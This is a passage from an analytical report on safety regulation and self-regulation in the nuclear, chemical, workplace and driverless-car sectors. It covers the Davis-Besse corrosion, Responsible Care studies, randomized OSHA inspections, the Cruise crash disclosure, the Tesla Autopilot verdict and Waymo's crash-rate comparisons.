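As with the airlines, it is hard to say what caused the improvement. Every utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and several states began to reward utilities for running their plants more of the time. Companies also merged, which put more plants under experienced managers.

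These figures also measure routine problems, not the chance of a disaster. American plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a meltdown, but that record is too short to settle how likely one is. If the true chance were 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year, a record this clean would still occur about 5 percent of the time, and the present fleet would average a meltdown about every 16 years.

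### Plants that changed hands

The sale of about half of the country's reactors allows a cleaner comparison. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold or transferred plants to companies that sold power at market prices. The utilities had been able to pass most of their costs on to customers, while the new owners kept whatever they saved. Many people feared the new owners would cut spending on safety.

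*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these plants with changes at plants that stayed with utilities. The measures were emergency shutdowns and other sudden changes in power, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them fell at the plants that changed hands, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. These plants also generated more electricity.

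Hausman thinks the explanation is lost revenue. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of money each day it is shut down, and good maintenance prevents shutdowns. Liability did not change when a plant was sold, so her study does not test the effect of the liability cap. She warned that the cap leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that her result depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants.

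The finding has not held up well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and method, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales do not seem to have caused the decline in safety that people had feared.

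But the prospect of losing revenue can also discourage caution. Taylor and Wolak point out that electricity prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $3 million an hour, so an owner who suspects a fault has a strong reason to keep the reactor running until the price drops.

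### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, came close to a much worse accident 25 years later. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles on the lid of its reactor vessel found a hole about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack for years and corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding in water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch.

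The corrosion had left plenty of signs. Rust clogged the filters of air monitors in the reactor building so fast that staff had to change them every couple of days. Photographs from a refueling in 2000 show rust-colored streaks on the lid. The owner, FirstEnergy, left some of the deposits in place, and they hid the steel underneath. INPO's inspectors had visited regularly and the NRC had inspectors stationed at the plant, but neither caught the corrosion. Davis-Besse scored well on the NRC's published performance indicators.

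In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refueling, at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost, and had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act.

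The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. The company also paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements its staff had made about earlier inspections. As at Boeing, the penalties were a small fraction of the business loss, and the prospect of that loss had not made anyone look under the deposits. An inspection would have cost money immediately, while the corrosion had not yet cost anything.

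The Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* (2011) reports that after the Fukushima disaster, critics again cited Davis-Besse as evidence that the NRC was not aggressive enough. Davis-Besse is also evidence about peer inspection. INPO's inspectors came from plants with similar equipment and schedules, so they knew what to look for but may also have been used to the same compromises. Because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily check what the inspectors had noticed.

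### A smaller role for the regulator

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reform itself to speed up reactor construction. The industry's trade association supported the order. In March 2026, the NRC (2026) adopted a smaller inspection program. Two resident inspectors will remain at each plant, but the larger teams that visit from regional offices will come less often or with fewer people. In 2025, seven of the resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed, by the NRC's count.

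The commissioners also expect fewer written findings of "very low safety significance" and have told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Writing up trivial faults wastes inspectors' effort, but clogged filters and stains were much of the evidence at Davis-Besse before anyone saw the hole.

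The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes him as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but INPO has never worked without a strong regulator behind it. It is too early to know how the new inspection program affects safety.

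### Why the owners policed one another

INPO depended on having few members. The chief executives could fit in one room, and each knew the others well enough to care what they thought. Their plants also used similar technology, so an inspector from one plant could understand another, and lessons from one often applied to others. Taylor and Wolak cite a comparison with France, where standard designs and a single owner for many plants brought high operating efficiency years earlier than in the United States.

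Above all, an accident at one plant threatened the rest. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks have no comparable fear because the economy cannot do without them. Oil companies share some of the damage from one another's disasters, but the National Commission noted that they are more varied, drill in very different places, and worry about revealing technical secrets to competitors. Utilities had less reason to keep secrets from one another because, for most of INPO's early history, they sold power in separate territories. Some people have proposed copying Price-Anderson for AI, which would reproduce the shared charge but not necessarily these conditions.

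These conditions are already weakening in the nuclear industry. Dozens of companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, are developing small reactors that differ from existing plants and from each other. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers, though another, Oklo, hoped to. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee such small reactors.

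The Price-Anderson Act gives these companies less reason to join than it gives the utilities. Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from retrospective premiums, so their owners and the utilities would not have to pay for accidents at each other's plants. Total liability for an accident at one of these smaller reactors is limited to $560 million, and the government pays any part of that not covered by the owner's insurance.

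## Chemical plants and workplaces: promises compared with outside inspection

Chemical companies feared that one company's accident would discredit them all, the same fear that had brought the nuclear utilities together. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. At first, members did not send inspectors to one another's plants. Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers can compare members with nonmembers, which they cannot do for nuclear power.

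### What the companies promised

The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members accepted ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, which covered pollution, process safety, employees' health, transport, products and relations with neighbors (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

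The code prescribed activities, not results. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. (Many AI developers' safety frameworks likewise leave the developer to judge whether it has complied.)

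No outsider had to check these reports. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled anyone, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. An association board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1992, campaigners phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question.

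### Did members clean up faster?

Supporters of such codes expect them to work without penalties, because companies with poor records will be embarrassed in front of their peers, managers will absorb new values, and engineers will exchange useful methods. Critics expect companies with poor records to join for the sake of their reputation and then do little.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which manufacturers must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

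Some listed chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity. If a plant releases *e*_c pounds of chemical *c* in a year, its total is

*E* = Σ *w*_c*e*_c.

The weight *w*_c is 1 divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the government. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated each plant's expected emissions for that year from its size and branch of the industry, and judged the plant by the difference between its actual and expected emissions.

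Companies that were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. Once the code began, the yearly rate of improvement in total weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. The whole industry cut its emissions by nearly half over the decade, and members got cleaner too.

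Companies chose whether to join, so it is hard to tell whether the code caused members' slower progress relative to their sector. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, that slower progress was no longer statistically significant. But this test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The code may also have drawn attention to non-members and pushed them to improve, in which case comparing members with them would hide some of its benefit. The study is therefore better evidence that members did not pull ahead than that the code made them worse.

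### More pollution, fewer accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that join and those that don't. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants, which should make the company more likely to join without directly affecting emissions at the plant being studied. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a New Jersey plant might persuade Dow to join, which would put its Louisiana plant in the program too, but that pressure would not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions.

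With this method, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so joining set a plant back roughly four years. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not spread to the company's others. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the draft had found a rise of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution relative to a plant's workforce, and only in some of its calculations.

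The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, which they estimated would still save $180 million a year. Membership reduced accidents by both estimates, and this is the best evidence that the code did some good without outside checks.

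A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A manager who learns at a trade association meeting how to prevent explosions has a reason to use the knowledge at once. But the advantage may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents from membership between 1995 and 2010. The early gains may have run out, or other companies may have caught up by copying members.

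### When outside certification became compulsory

In 1996, the association introduced voluntary reviews by industry peers, but the reviewers did not look for regulatory violations or measure emissions. In 2002, it announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and companies had until the end of 2007 to comply. They must renew the certificate every three years. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* quotes King as saying that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the program.

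Certification made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they do not support the idea that adding outside audits was enough to make the code effective.

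The scope of the audits helps explain this. An earlier version of the emissions study notes that a company needed a system for setting goals, checking progress and correcting problems, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. A plant with high emissions could therefore pass if it had such a system. Auditors were also often checking things that companies already had to do, because laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the code's original practices by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

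Other certification schemes have a better record. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also certifies systems instead of results. Vidovic and colleagues point to two careful studies in which certified plants cut pollution more than other plants did.

### The defense of voluntary codes

Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe Responsible Care as an attempt to change corporate culture. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it. Defenders also argue that a code spreads knowledge and makes later regulation easier. A trade association knows more than a regulator about how its members' plants work and can write practical standards sooner. Once companies have emergency plans and people to run them, a law that requires both is easier to pass and to obey.

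The growth in legal coverage from 13 to 75 percent fits this argument, since legislators and regulators eventually required most of what the code contained. But Bhopal prompted both the code and new laws. In 1992, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, issued a standard for preventing chemical accidents. Nobody knows whether such rules would have come earlier or later without Responsible Care. Companies adopted the code partly because they expected stricter regulation, and a code that reassures the public can also delay a law.

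The industry also replied that critics were judging a program that no longer existed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. That was a fair answer to King and Lenox, whose data ended in 1996, but the studies of certification cover the new system and did not find that it worked better.

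King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which backs up the nuclear industry's own inspectors. Their evidence could not show what effect such outsiders would have, because the chemical industry's code had none.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

Safety records at companies that volunteer for a program are a poor guide to whether it works. OSHA runs a voluntary program whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but a company needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. The Berkeley economist David Levine gave Congress an example in 2012. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the program's methods and the methods do nothing. By luck, some will have fewer injuries over the next two years. Only those firms can join, so the members will appear to have improved.

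Inspections present the opposite problem. Regulators often visit after an accident, so the workplaces they inspect tend to be dangerous. Injuries also usually fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes.

California's state regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, paired 409 of these workplaces with 409 that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. Each pair shared an industry and a region of the state. If several workplaces matched, the researchers took the one closest in number of employees. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups.

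They counted workers' compensation claims instead of using companies' own injury logs. Inspectors often make a company keep better logs, so the number of recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer.

Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of compensation claims by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers also looked for harm to the businesses, and Levine's testimony gives the probable ranges of the true effects.

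| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The first row shows that a loss of more than 1 percent of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker, since the data are consistent with a fall of 8 percent. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

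Cal/OSHA chose firms for inspection by lottery, but the researchers chose the comparison firms themselves because they did not have the list Cal/OSHA had drawn from. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms to visit. For these reasons, reviewers for the U.S. Department of Labor rated the evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". They still accepted that inspections probably explained at least part of the improvement, because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

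### The larger federal trial

The same three researchers later studied a federal lottery for workplace inspections, in which they knew which workplaces were chosen and which were not. It covered 13,251 workplaces, most with two to four times the national injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years. If inspections did nothing, a difference that large would still occur about 7 percent of the time, slightly more than researchers usually accept.

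That figure understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of those not chosen within three years. In the published analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. They also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

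Other evaluations are less encouraging. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces just above and below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's inspection list. Inspections reduced the more serious cases in the following year but had no effect after that. *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design* (Cave, Dieterle and colleagues, 2017) found no significant effect across 2,520 worksites, but the trial lacked the statistical power to detect a modest one. Together, the studies suggest that a single inspection prevents a small share of injuries, perhaps as much as a tenth, but how long the benefit lasts is unclear.

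Inspections are still a good return on the money spent. A federal inspection of this kind cost OSHA about $3,400. Levine estimated that a California inspection saved roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, though he stressed that this figure relied on many assumptions. The estimate uses the full 26 percent drop in costs, so the savings would be much lower if the weaker results are right.

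### What one press release was worth

OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 percent of the country's 8 million covered workplaces in 2016. Inspections therefore affect most employers only if they hear what happened to others.

In May 2009, OSHA standardized how it issued press releases about serious violators. If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, OSHA would normally send a release to local newspapers and the trade press. A typical release listed missing guardrails and unsafe wiring at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

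*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to measure how publicity affected other employers. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to be in the news. If workplaces near the first then improve more than those near the second, publicity is the likely reason. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so companies had no reason to bargain for a penalty just below it. But OSHA's own staff could know the cutoff, so the comparison also depends on inspectors not having deliberately raised the worst offenders' fines above it.

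Johnson's 2017 draft reports that after a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection also became less common, so employers were improving more than their paperwork. In the published paper, Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the conversion method, but even the lower figure is large. News coverage reaches workplaces across a whole district, whereas an inspection mainly affects the one inspected.

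The improvement appeared only where labor unions were strong. Johnson infers that employers feared how workers would respond to the news, for example by demanding safer conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association noted in a summary of the research that publicity may achieve much less where workers have little bargaining power or no local paper covers the story.

The result does not show that press releases can replace inspectors, because each release described violations that an inspector had found, and the penalty gave reporters a story. The study also measures only how well employers obeyed existing rules, not whether publicity makes them less candid about other dangers. The nuclear industry kept its inspection reports confidential to avoid that loss of candor.

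### Why the results may not apply to disasters

Researchers can measure a 9 percent fall in injuries because injuries are common. Suppose instead that a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, and that inspections would halve it. Researchers could inspect 1,500 plants for ten years and leave another 1,500 uninspected. On average, they would record 0.75 disasters in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The most likely result in the inspected group would be no disasters, and nobody could tell whether the inspections had worked.

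Counting lesser events is not a reliable substitute. Guardrails prevent falls, but not accidents caused by a corroded pipe or a badly designed control system. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had good safety scores despite corrosion in its reactor lid. An inspector who visits once and checks for known violations is likely to find a missing guardrail, but much less likely to find a fault that the plant's own engineers have not recognized.

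## Driverless cars: compulsory crash reports, lost permits and jury verdicts

Road crashes, like workplace injuries, are common enough to yield useful statistics, and driverless cars record theirs in detail. Driverless cars are also an AI product in everyday use. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Regulators, prosecutors and juries have all acted against companies that automate driving, so the industry has already faced every mechanism from compulsory reporting to punitive damages.

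### What a company must report

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered carmakers and developers to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

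The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that swerves and makes two others collide counts as involved even if nothing touches it. The company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, so it must still report if the system switched off a moment before the impact.

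| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated car struck something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

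The time allowed for reporting a crash starts when the company hears of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has checked the facts. A late or false report can cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

These terms date from June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report a serious crash, and operators of driverless cars had to report any damage, however small, including when a car scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot. The 2025 version also stopped requiring most duplicate reports and routine updates with no new information.

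### What the reports leave out

Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, so NHTSA's published crash totals cannot show whose cars are safer. A company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with ten if its cars drove far more miles. Carmakers and insurers often disagree about regulation, but both complain about this gap. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' association, says the missing mileage limits what anyone can learn from the data.

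Companies also detect some crashes more reliably than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a driverless taxi usually sends its operator detailed data at once, but many privately owned cars with Level 2 systems send little or nothing. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later when NTSB investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that program to report crashes. The duty to report begins only when a company knows of a crash, so the order gives companies a reason not to look for crashes.

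Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three items an outside engineer would most want: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

The reports need a lot of cleaning before researchers can use them. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, removed hundreds of duplicates from the records for 2021 to 2024, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They then discarded about a quarter of the remaining incidents because the car was off public roads, a person was driving, or there had been no real crash. Of the 736 crashes left, only 22 percent were serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. IIHS (2026) has asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location and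 to stop companies from redacting whole accounts of crashes.

Another gap in the order is that it covers only crashes. If a driverless car enters a closed lane but hits nothing, the order does not require a report, and NHTSA has no equivalent of the database in which pilots describe their near misses.

### What Cruise did not mention

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023 and expanding to other cities. On October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, according to Local News Matters (2024). Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

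A human driver hit the pedestrian first, and an attentive person driving in the Cruise car's place might have hit her too. But the car then dragged her because its software failed, and Cruise did not tell regulators plainly about the dragging.

The next day, Cruise staff showed officials a video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody raised it in the meetings. The staff had planned to rely on the video to show it, and poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, said it saw only the part up to the first stop and heard about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to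 NHTSA.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

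The fines came later and were small. A California commission that regulates taxi services collected $112,500. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash*, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Like Boeing, Cruise got a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It had to cooperate with investigators and file annual reports. Officials gave it credit for its internal inquiry (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

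In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause.

Concealing the dragging probably hurt Cruise at least as much as the crash did. All three fines were for what it told officials or failed to tell them. A software update dealt with the dragging, but Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again. The DMV also judged the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended Cruise's permits even if the company had been candid, but candor would have given Cruise a better chance of getting them back quickly. Cruise had little chance of keeping the dragging secret, because the car had filmed the crash and several agencies were asking for the video.

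### A jury divides the blame

With a Level 2 system, a crash usually involves a human driver's mistake as well as the manufacturer's choices. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly hurt Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

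Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them watching the road, and encouraged them to trust the system too much. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that their lawyer called even the name Autopilot misleading. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator.

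In August 2025, the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but his share would have been about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay.

Data from the car was important in the case. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find a key record of the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the record from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the impact. Tesla then acknowledged receiving the data but denied hiding it deliberately. After an air crash, independent investigators receive the flight recorders, whereas these plaintiffs first had to rely on the company they were suing.

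Recorded data can also clear a manufacturer. A Tesla crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

### The argument on appeal

Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is still pending, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company in July.

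The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The owner of the tugboat without a radio made much the same defense in 1932 and lost. A harder question is whether such features would have cost less than the harm they would have prevented, and the jury sided with the plaintiffs on that question.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished for a crash that was mainly the driver's fault. But a share of fault measures how much each party contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. A company could behave very badly and still be less to blame for a crash than a driver who was looking at the floor.

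The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, reduce the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the award only if the court counts Tesla's share of the compensatory damages alone, which would put the limit at about $128 million. Counting the victims' whole loss would put it at $387 million, more than the current punitive award.

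Tesla's total bill is 5.7 times its share of the loss. Under Shavell's theory, that would be the right amount for deterrence if Tesla had to pay for only about one in six of the harms it was responsible for. Nobody has measured that proportion, but it may well be low, since a crash victim may never learn that Autopilot was on.

The verdict seems to have made Tesla more eager to settle. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a suit over a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had called the name Autopilot misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026. In a settlement like this, Tesla pays the victims, but other carmakers and regulators learn much less than they would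 from a trial.

### Does Waymo crash less than people do?

Unlike its competitors, Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities.

| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes people would report to police | 68% fewer |
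| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes with injuries | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

The IIHS study is the more persuasive of the two because the institute does not sell driverless cars, though it relied on Waymo for the mileage and included only 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 percent more in Austin, where it had driven little.

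Waymo's own figures run through June 2026. Its staff published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), and anyone can download the data. The company adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people never report. These adjustments have a large effect. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than its estimate for human drivers in San Francisco and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix, yet its cars have similar rates in the two cities, 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. Nearly all of the difference comes from the human estimate, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

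The 95 percent figure means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it obtains a police report that lists it as serious. With so few cases, one or two late reports would change the percentage noticeably. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since at the national average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three over the same distance.

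Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on NHTSA's definition of a crash. *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that found no bodily injury claims over about 3.8 million driverless miles, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers. At the human rate, there would have been about four claims, and the chance of having none would have been less than 2 percent. A later study by the two companies, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92 percent fewer injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers.

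TechSpot sets out the main objections to the IIHS comparison. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so Waymo may have a smaller advantage over an attentive one. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent for human drivers, and slower crashes do less damage. The first objection matters less if the aim is to compare Waymo with the traffic it would replace, which includes drunk drivers. The second is more serious, and Waymo's adjustment for location only partly corrects for it.

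These objections are unlikely to explain all of the advantage in injury crashes, because it is so large and appears in so many comparisons. However, Waymo's figures cover city streets but not freeways, where the company had its worst trouble in 2026.

### The same fault twice

NHTSA can press a company to recall a car with a safety defect. For a driverless car, the remedy is usually a software update. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that might hit chains and gates. That December, it recalled more than 3,000 because some had passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported repeated violations, including some after Waymo first updated the software.

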